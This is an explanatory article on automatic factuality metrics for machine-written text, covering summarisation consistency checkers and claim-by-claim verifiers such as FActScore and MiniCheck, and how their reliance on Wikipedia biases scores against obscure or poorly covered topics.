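# Automatic factuality scores for generated text and their bias toward topics well covered by Wikipedia

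## What a factuality score measures, and why it usually rests on Wikipedia

An automatic factuality score is a software estimate of how much of a machine-written text is true. Researchers use such scores to compare language models, mostly because checking by hand is slow and expensive. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short model-written biographies, at a cost of about $4 each. Software can't check a text directly against the world, so most scores come from comparing it with a single document or a large collection such as Wikipedia.

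A score that gives one point for each statement Wikipedia confirms, and zero otherwise, can rate two true statements differently. A model might write that Mary I of England was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon. Wikipedia confirms this, so the statement scores 1. The model might also write that Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation, published a memoir called *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. Min and colleagues looked up the memoir in 2023 after ChatGPT had mentioned it, and found it on Google Books but not in Wikipedia, so this statement would have scored 0.

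### Truth, support and faithfulness

A statement is true if the world is as the statement describes it. It is supported if it is confirmed by a chosen knowledge source (the whole collection a checker may draw on). It is faithful if it is confirmed by one particular document, usually the one the model had to summarise.

An invented example shows how these differ. A local newspaper's profile of a botanist, Ana Reis, correctly says that she has described twelve species of moss but wrongly gives her birth year as 1961. Her short Wikipedia article gives the right year, 1962, but doesn't mention moss. She also once taught in Porto, which neither text mentions.

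| Claim in the model's text | True? | Supported by Wikipedia? | Faithful to the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis was born in 1961 | No | No (contradicted) | Yes |
| Reis was born in 1962 | Yes | Yes | No (contradicted) |
| Reis described twelve species of moss | Yes | No (absent) | Yes |
| Reis taught in Porto | Yes | No (absent) | No (absent) |

A model that repeats the newspaper's mistake is a perfectly faithful summariser. One that silently corrects it is unfaithful and right.

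Min and colleagues say explicitly that their score measures support, meaning whether a source that users trust confirms each statement. They don't assume a single global truth. The 0 for Wardere's memoir is therefore consistent with their definition, and it is an error only if someone reads the score as a measure of truth.

That mistake is easy to make because the field's terms have shifted in meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how "hallucination" first meant output not grounded in the model's input and later came to cover any fluent falsehood. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, proposes separating the terms again. Factuality would mean agreement with established world knowledge, and hallucination would mean inconsistency with the model's training data or prompt. Usage has not settled, so the only safe way to interpret a score is to check which texts its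 designers compared.

### Claims, evidence and verdicts

Checkers mostly work on claims, which are short statements taken from a text that can each be checked on their own. Some papers call them atomic facts. The checker compares each claim with a set of passages called the evidence. This comparison is a standard task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. In fact-checking, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis.

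Min and colleagues' data includes examples of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. One Wikipedia sentence states that the staff of the newspaper *Românul* came to include Zamfir Arbore, which entails the claim that he was on its staff. Another states that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2020, which contradicts the claim that he became one in November 2023. The page on the actor Kang Ji-hwan doesn't mention charity, so it is neutral toward the claim that he has donated money to various charities. The procedure doesn't test whether the premise, here the Wikipedia text, is true.

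Entailment, contradiction and neutrality give the verdicts supported, refuted and unverifiable. Many scores combine refuted and unverifiable claims as "not supported". Min and colleagues do this, and they examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI, a system that answers with the help of web search. The claims were unsupported for different reasons. A specific Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. Min and colleagues classed another 7 as page-level contradictions, which often means that a page lacks something it ought to mention if the claim were true.

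That is an argument from silence, and its strength depends on the page. If neither the actress Julia Faye's page nor the page for the 1934 film *Cleopatra* connects the two, that is fair evidence against a claim that *Cleopatra* was one of her notable films. Silence about an actor's charitable giving is much weaker evidence, and silence on a three-paragraph page about a minor figure is almost no evidence.

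How much the merger can cost is clearest where the evidence is thinnest. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied question answering, where the evidence is often just a short reference answer. They write R ⊨ c when the reference R gives enough evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. Mere lack of support, R ⊭ c, is a much weaker condition than contradiction. From these they define two tests:

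- Reference faithfulness: an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim c with R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: an answer is a hallucination only if R ⊨ ¬c for some claim c, or if some specific claim in it (a date, a name, a number) is false.

The tests give the same result for a correct answer with no added detail, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail, but their results differ for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks.

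Valjakka and colleagues had an annotator label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then ran a strict NLI check on them with a one-line reference as the premise. The annotator accepted about 500 answers, but the NLI check flagged 468 of those as hallucinations. It missed only 6 of the roughly 400 actual hallucinations. The 94% false-alarm rate doesn't transfer to Wikipedia, which contains far more information than those references. The same kind of error still occurs there, because an NLI model can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the evidence covers neither.

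The checker's instructions also affect the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the correct answers when its prompt was built around faithfulness, but 76 when the prompt distinguished absence of support from contradiction. The same change reduced the count for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 84 to 54, so two strong models had applied the first prompt quite differently.

### Two families of method

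Summarisation consistency metrics are older tools that check whether a summary stays within its source document. Some apply NLI, with the document as premise and the summary as hypothesis. Others generate questions from the summary, answer them from the document, and compare the answers. These metrics need no search step because the document is given, and they measure faithfulness to it. Researchers have nonetheless used the same methods as a proxy for truth. Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, for instance, used entailment as a rough proxy for the factuality of generated biographies. Across natural language generation, researchers seem rarely to justify their choice of metric. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 110 papers from 2023 and found no stated rationale for about 77% of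 the metric uses. Most of those uses involved general text-similarity metrics, so the figure is only indirect evidence about factuality scores.

Claim-by-claim fact-checking starts without a given document to check the text against. A program splits the text into claims and searches a knowledge source for evidence on each one. A fact-checking model, also called a verifier, then judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The share of claims judged "supported" is the text's factual precision. A well-known metric of this kind is FActScore, by Min and colleagues. The text is split into claims because sentences are often part right and part wrong. In their data, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. These metrics measure whether the knowledge source supports each claim, so the score depends on which source is chosen.

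### Why Wikipedia

The reference source is very often English Wikipedia, for mostly sensible reasons. It is broad and free to download and reuse. Min and colleagues judged its coverage of people reasonable across nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. They also needed a source that rarely contradicts itself, because a claim can't be clearly judged if one page supports it and another contradicts it.

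Wikipedia is also convenient because people building a new metric can reuse existing models and datasets. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, and researchers built many of the standard fact-checking datasets from it, including FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer and VitaminC.

The assumption that Wikipedia is consistent with itself holds up fairly well. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia, searched the rest of it for contradictions with an AI system, and checked the candidates by hand. They confirmed 23 inconsistent facts, or 3.3%, with a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate could be higher, since the system can miss contradictions. In the FEVEROUS dataset, other evidence in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported.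 In one case, a Wikipedia table dates the creation of a French ducal title 23 years too early. A checker that retrieves such a table can mark a false claim as supported. For obscure topics, though, information missing from Wikipedia is probably a larger problem than these errors.

### The documented gaps

Much of the evidence on gaps comes from counting people. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) audited 6.5 million people in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, as it stood on 6 August 2026. About 53% of citizenship statements were for countries in Western Europe and North America, which have 14% of the world's population. Only 38% of the people had a citizenship statement at all, so the 53% describes the better-documented part of the database. The tilt is similar in Wikipedia's own geotagged content, which *A Taxonomy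 of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) reports is strongly biased toward the United States and Western Europe.

Women were the subject of 20.38% of the roughly 2.14 million biographies in English Wikipedia on 20 June 2026, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write biographies of women. Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone*, a notice from Wikimedia Australia, puts the share at 15.5% when the project began in 2015. In the data collected for *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025), women's share of new biographies rose from 6.98% in 2001 to 23.24% in 2022.

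Raw shares don't show whether a woman is less likely to have an article than a man with the same record. A review of Wikipedia research, *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), says that she is, citing earlier work on women and people of color. The gap has since reversed in at least one field. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a census of 5,825 biology professors at US research universities, in which women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018 but 25% more likely in 2024. Bayer and Czarking0 find it plausible that editing campaigns such as Women in Red caused the reversal. If so, coverage can shift within a few years for reasons unrelated to the people covered.

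Widening the source to the open web does not remove the gender gap. Fan and Gardent compared Wikipedia biographies with the web pages returned by a search for the same people. The overlap was 39.8% for biographies in general and 24.9% for a set about women, many of whom were scientists or from Asia and Africa.

English Wikipedia also lacks some facts found in the other language editions, of which there are more than 300. *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages* (2024) compared 2,700 biography pages in English, Russian and French and found large differences in the facts they contain. In *WikiGap*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of Apple's chief executive Tim Cook, whose association with the Russia–Ukraine war was mentioned only in the Russian edition. Switching to a local edition means relying on far fewer articles. The Swahili edition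 had about 127,000 articles in September 2026 and the Kannada edition about 35,000 in November, while the English one had almost 7 million by 2024, according to *Life Histories of Taboo Knowledge Artifacts* (2024).

Evaluators are partly responsible for the gap in coverage of recent events, because they freeze a copy of Wikipedia so that others can reproduce their results. Min and colleagues' copy dates from 1 April 2023. Anyone who still uses it in December 2026 will find no support for true claims about the past three and a half years, even if editors have kept the live pages up to date.

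Most specialists have no Wikipedia article. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) reports that 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men in the census of biologists had a biography. Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, in which the number of published articles did not predict having a page in German Wikipedia. Working at a university of applied sciences reduced the odds of having one by more than four fifths. Coverage also varies by subject. *Life Histories of Taboo Knowledge Artifacts* lists mental health, LGBTQ subjects, and hip hop and Latin music performers among the areas where earlier studies found gaps in content or quality.

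Nearly all of these figures count people, pages or statements, but a factuality score depends on a topic's coverage, meaning the share of true claims about it that the knowledge source contains. A person can have a page and still have poor coverage. Everyone in Min and colleagues' hand-checked sample had a Wikipedia page, including Wardere. Yet when the researchers searched the whole web for evidence for 30 unsupported claims about the rarer people, they found support for 3.

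In the same study, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. Much of that fall may be because the model knows less about obscure people, but some could also come from true claims missing from Wikipedia or from mistakes in the checking. The score alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

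## Checking text against a given document with summarisation metrics

A summarisation consistency metric checks text against a given document and does not search for evidence, so any error in its score comes from the comparison.

Researchers began building these metrics because the older scores mostly counted shared words. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" shares nearly all its words with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver", which contradicts it. Word-counting scores have still remained popular. BLEU and ROUGE, the two best known, accounted for 187 of 634 metric uses in the 2023 papers that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed.

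### Training on planted errors: FactCC

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, treated the problem as classification. Given a news article and one summary sentence, their model FactCC decides whether the sentence is consistent with the article. They had no training data, and crowdworkers agreed with each other too little to supply it. So they looked at what summarisers of the day got wrong, which was mostly names, numbers and pronouns, and manufactured similar errors:

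1. Take a random sentence from an article. It is consistent with the article by construction.
2. Translate it by machine into another language and back, which gives a paraphrase that should still be consistent.
3. Swap a name, number or pronoun, or add or remove a "not". The new sentence counts as inconsistent. One swap turned a $12.6 million lien into a $3.45 million one.
4. Duplicate or delete a few words at random, so that the model learns to tolerate clumsy wording.

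This produced about a million examples. FactCC then reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summarisers, which the researchers had labelled themselves. Balanced accuracy is the usual yardstick for these checkers:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, however few errors the test contains. The same underlying model scored only about 52% when the researchers trained it on general NLI data or on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They suggest that those datasets differ too much from news articles and lack the errors specific to summarisers. FactCC's remaining mistakes mostly involved common-sense errors, which people spot easily but which nobody had a rule for adding to its training data.

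### Comparing sentence by sentence: SummaC

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed the poor results of NLI models to a mismatch in text length. NLI datasets mostly pair single sentences, but researchers had been feeding the models whole articles. In one example, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. When Laban and colleagues compared the texts one sentence at a time, the last sentence never scored above 0.04.

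The simpler of their two metrics works like this:

1. Split the document into M sentences and the summary into N sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair. Call the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j E_ij.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest value over all document sentences.
4. Average those N values.

score = (1/N) × Σ_j max_i E_ij

Suppose the document is a three-sentence version of the newspaper profile of Ana Reis, the invented botanist. It gives the wrong birth year for her (she was born in 1962). A model writes two sentences from this document. The entailment scores below are also invented, but their size is realistic.

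| Document sentence | "Reis has described a dozen moss species." | "She runs the museum's herbarium." |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Reis was born in 1961. | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| She has described twelve species of moss. | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Since 2009 she has run the herbarium at the city museum. | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The score is (0.97 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.96.

Now the model adds a third sentence, "She once taught in Porto." This is true, but the profile doesn't mention it. The new sentence's entailment scores might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, so its maximum is 0.04. The text's score falls to (0.97 + 0.95 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.65.

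If the third sentence were instead "Reis was born in 1961", which is false but appears in the profile, it might get 0.98 and raise the score to 0.97. "Reis has never worked in a museum" contradicts the profile and might get 0.01, for a score of 0.64. Because the metric uses only the entailment probability, a false sentence that contradicts the profile lowers the score almost exactly as much as a true sentence that the profile doesn't mention.

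If every sentence in a text is true and the NLI model makes no mistakes, the score is roughly the share of those sentences that the document supports. In that case, the score measures how much of the text the document covers rather than how accurate the text is.

Laban and colleagues call a summary that adds correct background accurate but inconsistent, and they want the metric to flag it. This is partly because earlier work had found that most of what summarisers added was wrong. That finding was about summarisers from around 2020. It's a poor guide to current models answering questions, because a strict NLI check flagged many correct answers in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues.

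Taking a maximum also makes the score sensitive to a single outlier, so the second SummaC metric sorts all the entailment scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns to turn the histogram into one number. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six summary datasets, five points above earlier methods. But on a later benchmark of mostly model-written claims, it scored 62.1%, below the simpler version's 67.9%.

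### Comparing answers: QAGS and QAFactEval

Wang, Cho and Lewis's metric, QAGS, uses questions to check a summary against its source. A program picks names and noun phrases from the summary, and a model writes questions that have them as answers. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. In their example, a summary of a rugby match credited a try to the wrong player. When asked who scored his first try of the season, the second model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article.

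QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On XSum, whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase more heavily, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.13. Training the question-generating model on Wikipedia articles instead of news lowered QAGS's correlation by about 0.03 on the first set and 0.02 on the second.

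In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested alternatives for each of the four components: choosing the answers, writing the questions, answering them, and comparing the answers. The best combination beat earlier question-answering metrics by 14% on the SummaC datasets. It drops any question that can't be answered from the summary, since such questions are usually faulty, and gives a zero to any remaining question that can't be answered from the source. "Where did Reis once teach?" has no answer in the profile, so the true sentence about Porto would lower the text's score here too.

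### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore (2023) replaced specialised training data with a large amount of general data. It is a single model trained on 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim, converted from datasets for seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase detection and fact-checking. To score a text, AlignScore splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens (word pieces) and the text into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores, much as SummaC does. The longer chunks let the model combine evidence from neighbouring sentences.

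Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that AlignScore responds unreliably to small changes in spelling and formatting. Misspelling Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" lowered the score of a claim about her only from 0.99 to 0.97, while writing "2000 ft" for "2,000 ft" lowered another claim's score from 0.98 to 0.02. A model they trained on about a tenth as much data, cleaned and supplemented with examples of altered names and numbers, did better on average.

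AlignScore averaged 86.2 on a benchmark of eleven datasets, on a scale where 50 is chance. Without the three datasets related to its training material, including the Wikipedia-based FEVER and VitaminC, it averaged 82.0.

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) returned to synthetic data but used language models to write it. They wanted a small checker that could handle a sentence containing several facts, each with evidence spread over several sentences. One of their two methods starts with a claim written by a person. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then turns all the sentences into a document. To get a document that does not support the claim, it writes another version with one sentence missing. The other method removes sentences from real documents.

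MiniCheck's training data combined 14,000 such examples with 21,000 from an NLI dataset. The same paper introduced a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, made up of ten datasets (later eleven) of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. MiniCheck averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, against 75.3% for GPT-4, 70.4% for AlignScore and 66.5% for QAFactEval. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting each sentence into separate claims before checking, a common step in fact-checking without a given document, made little difference to either model's accuracy.

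Tang and colleagues relabelled both "contradiction" and "neutral" in the NLI data as "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in their benchmark. They therefore trained MiniCheck to give the same label to claims that the document refutes and claims that it never mentions.

### What is used now

The older metrics are now mostly baselines, although researchers still apply several of them. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the top five systems on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 15 November 2026 were all "decision models". A decision model returns a probability for each possible answer to a fixed question and writes no text. Several companies, including Cloudflare, Perplexity and Bespoke Labs, released such models in 2026. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max had the best published average, 79.5%.

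Hobbs and Hinson work for Genstrata, which makes a competing product. The product queries two decision models, then a general-purpose model unless both confidently agree that the document supports a claim. It averaged 79.51%, with a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5, statistically tying it with the leader. The two decision models alone accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones.

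Small trained checkers are still much cheaper to run than large general-purpose models. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that its evaluation cost $0.10 with its own open 8-billion-parameter checker and $15.30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### How far the metrics agree with each other and with people

An average accuracy of 75% or 80% doesn't show which claims a checker gets wrong, or whether it more often accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-tested five metrics on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, splitting one dataset into four for a total of 14. Two of the metrics were OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted to judge whether the document supports a claim. The other three were versions of MiniCheck.

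GPT-4-turbo and the largest MiniCheck had nearly the same average accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims as unsupported. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both models flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The result was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9.

Two checkers with equal accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On ExpertQA, which contains model answers to questions written by experts, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck both scored about 60%. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

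These habits distort estimates of how often a system makes things up. The worst case came from summaries of interviews. Two metrics with almost identical balanced accuracy on that dataset, 68.5% and 68.8%, gave these estimates for one summarisation system:

| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | MiniCheck (RoBERTa version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are unsupported | 19.2% | 6.3% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with at least one unsupported claim | 49.0% | 19.2% | 78.8% |

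The errors are larger in the second row because one wrong verdict is enough to change the label of a whole summary. The direction of the error also varied between datasets, so correcting for it requires labelling some of the new material by hand.

The metrics were more reliable for ranking systems than for estimating absolute rates. On the datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs and the largest MiniCheck misjudged 20%. In every such case, the metric either found a significant difference that the human labels didn't show or missed one that they did. No metric ranked the worse system higher when the human labels showed a clear difference.

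Godbole and Jia also found that the metrics' verdicts depend partly on wording. They measured the share of a claim's two-word sequences that appear in the document. The metrics more often rejected supported claims when this share was low, which penalises heavy paraphrase, and missed unsupported claims when it was high. In summaries and long answers, the metrics detected only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the document's wording.

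Checkers showed a similar bias against claims that draw on distant parts of a document. Many can read only a few hundred words at once, so a program splits the document into chunks, checks the claim against each one and keeps the best result. Godbole and Jia tested the largest MiniCheck model on whole documents and on 500-token chunks. On WiCE, which pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite, splitting raised the share of supported claims that the model wrongly rejected from 15.7% to 35.7%. The effect was greatest when words from the claim ended up in different chunks. In those cases, more than 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way.

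MiniCheck returns a number, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a claim counts as supported. Godbole and Jia adjusted the cut-off until the estimated error rate matched the human labels for one system, then applied it to five others. This worked fairly well. On answers to web search questions, the estimated error rate was off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, down from 14.4. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy instead put it off by 20.2 points, so tuning for balanced accuracy can make the estimate worse.

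### Specialised and long documents

Accuracy differs between kinds of document, often by more than it differs between metrics. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi ran AlignScore on ten sets of summaries into which a language model had inserted errors. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the metric ranks a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one. It was 91.5% for company earnings calls, 82.1% for scientific papers, 72.3% for Shakespeare and 61.6% for legislative bills. Their improved model scored only 72.1% on the bills.

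*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on long documents, including both SummaC versions, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The documents were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or replacing a statement with an equivalent negation. A sound metric should give the original and the rewrite about the same score.

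None of the metrics gave stable scores throughout. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased, negated and shortened summaries of the court judgments, and were steadier on the stories. MiniCheck's scores changed little except on negated summaries, where they were also least stable for the court judgments.

With two neighbouring sentences included on each side of the retrieved evidence, MiniCheck gave the original legal summaries an average score of 0.60, the original story summaries 0.19 and the original answers based on computer science papers 0.15. Experts wrote the story summaries, so their low score is more likely due to errors by the metric than errors in the summaries. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these texts, so their results show that the scores are unstable but not how accurate they are in each domain.

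LLM-AggreFact has human labels. The table combines results from Tang and colleagues with the November 2026 leaderboard scores in Hobbs and Hinson. Both sets of results are balanced accuracy on the same test data.

| Dataset | What it contains | AlignScore (2023) | MiniCheck (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Model answers, with documents found afterwards | 85.3 | 86.2 | 89.0 |
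| LFQA | Long answers written from retrieved documents | 84.5 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | 66.0 | 72.2 | 87.1 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Whole news summaries, each treated as one claim | 52.4 | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 58.3 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

Checkers' scores rose 21 points in three years on the Wikipedia sentences and 2 points on the answers to experts' questions. The datasets differ in more than subject, so these gains don't show that checkers have improved on encyclopedic material and stalled on specialist material. Length clearly matters for AggreFact-CNN, where Genstrata's system, which breaks each claim into parts, reached 76.5%.

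Faulty labels may explain part of the low ExpertQA scores. An audit cited in *FaithLens* judged 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and another dataset to be ambiguous and 6.6% to be mislabelled. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) gives MiniCheck 78.8 on ExpertQA, almost 20 points above the figure in the table. The two tests may not be directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that much of ExpertQA's apparent difficulty comes from the choice of examples and the scoring method. MiniCheck still scored about 10 points higher on WiCE in *Verifying the Verifiers*, so the kind of material probably makes some difference too.

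### From summaries to open-ended text

In summarisation, the task supplies the document, but when a user asks a model who Ana Reis is, the evaluator has to supply one. That choice affects the score as much as anything in the text does. Suppose the evaluator adds one sentence from Reis's CV to the newspaper profile: "From 1998 to 2001 she lectured at the University of Porto." The claim that she once taught in Porto might now score 0.94, which would bring the score of the unchanged three-sentence text from 0.65 back up to 0.95.

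Even in summarisation, the source may lack the facts needed to check a summary. The XSum dataset uses the first sentence of each news article as the summary and the rest as the source. That first sentence often contains facts, such as people's first names, that appear nowhere else in the article. Wang, Cho and Lewis found that this made a summariser's mistakes hard to detect, both for people and with the QAGS metric, so they put the missing sentence back into the source before scoring.

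The meaning of "unsupported" also changes. In a summary, material from outside the document is a fault even if it is true. When a model answers an open question, there may be no particular document it should stay within. LLM-AggreFact includes both situations. In the part that Godbole and Jia analysed, about 19% to 20% of the claims in the interview summaries were unsupported, compared with 83% of the ChatGPT claims in FactCheck-GPT, where the documents came from a search done after ChatGPT had written the text. The labels record only whether the paired document supports the claim, so the 83% includes true claims paired with a document that didn't support them.

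An evaluator can supply several documents and keep each claim's highest score, as Tang and colleagues do. An extra document can then raise a claim's score but never lower it, even if the claim is false. A claim about a topic with fifty documents therefore has more chances of matching a similarly worded sentence than a claim about a topic with one. The results of Mujahid and colleagues fit this pattern. On the legal judgments and the stories, broad claims that resembled many parts of the source scored lower than specific ones. On the computer science papers, where each answer drew on several documents, many of the metrics scored the broad claims higher. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several papers may have repeated the same statement.

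## Checking text with no given document: claims, search and verdicts

Most pipelines that check a text without a source document share six steps:

1. Split the text into claims. "She has described twelve species of moss and runs a herbarium" contains two.
2. Make each claim self-contained, for example by replacing "she" with "the botanist Ana Reis".
3. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
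4. Search the knowledge source for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Give each claim a verdict, usually just "supported" or "not supported".
6. Average the verdicts.

FActScore, from 2023, does without steps 2 and 3. Later pipelines mostly add them, and some merge steps to save time and money.

### FActScore

Suppose a model M answers a prompt x with a text y. Let A_y be the list of claims in y, and C the knowledge source. Min and colleagues define the score of the text and then the score of the model:

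f(y) = (1/|A_y|) × Σ_{a in A_y} 1[C supports a]

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

The term 1[C supports a] is 1 if the source C supports the claim a and 0 if it doesn't. The definition assumes that whether C supports a claim is never debatable, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in C don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well.

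For the human study, three systems were each asked for biographies of 183 people drawn from Wikidata, all with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split the biographies into claims, and freelancers corrected the splits. Other freelancers then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system.

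| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| If a refusal counted as 0 | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| If irrelevant claims didn't count | about 49% | about 65% | about 85% |

The last two rows are recalculated from the published shares of each label. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, which raises the score of a model that declines the hard prompts. Counting refusals as zero halves ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT, from 16 points to 8. FActScore also counts irrelevant claims as unsupported. This lowers PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

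The score also doesn't measure how much a model writes. In a later run on biographies of 500 other people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 averaged 61 claims each and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims along with the score.

They also built an automatic estimator to replace the freelancers. It takes the claims from InstructGPT, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each one, and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. They compared several versions with the human scores:

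| Who judged the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, without retrieval | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT, with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with passages, plus a word-probability test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

When ChatGPT judged the claims without retrieval, it gave InstructGPT nearly double the human score and ranked PerplexityAI, the best system, last. Min and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT hadn't memorised enough about these people to judge the claims. With retrieval, it ranked the systems correctly, and its score for InstructGPT fell to within about 5 points of the human one.

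The widely quoted error rate of under 2% holds only if the best version is chosen for each system. It is also the error in the average score, which can be small even if many individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than the LLaMA version, but most of its mistakes were in passing unsupported claims. The LLaMA version erred in both directions, so its mistakes largely cancelled out in the average.

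Such cancelling depends on how many claims are supported in the first place. If the true share is p, and the checker wrongly rejects a share α of supported claims and wrongly accepts a share β of unsupported ones, it will report on average:

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

With α and β both at 20%, the estimate is correct at p = 50%, but it is 68% at p = 80% and about 30% at p = 16%. An estimator that looks accurate over a mixed set of people can therefore give estimates that are too low for famous people and too high for obscure ones.

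### SAFE, VeriScore and the recall term

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, then has a language model rewrite each claim to stand alone and discard claims that seem irrelevant. For each remaining claim, the model writes five search queries by default and judges the results.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that the relevance check also threw out claims worth checking, and that SAFE kept opinions and personal anecdotes such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their pipeline extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with enough detail about time and place to identify it. It reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so the claims are self-contained without a separate rewriting step. The pipeline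 then searches Google once for each claim, using the claim as the query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten result snippets.

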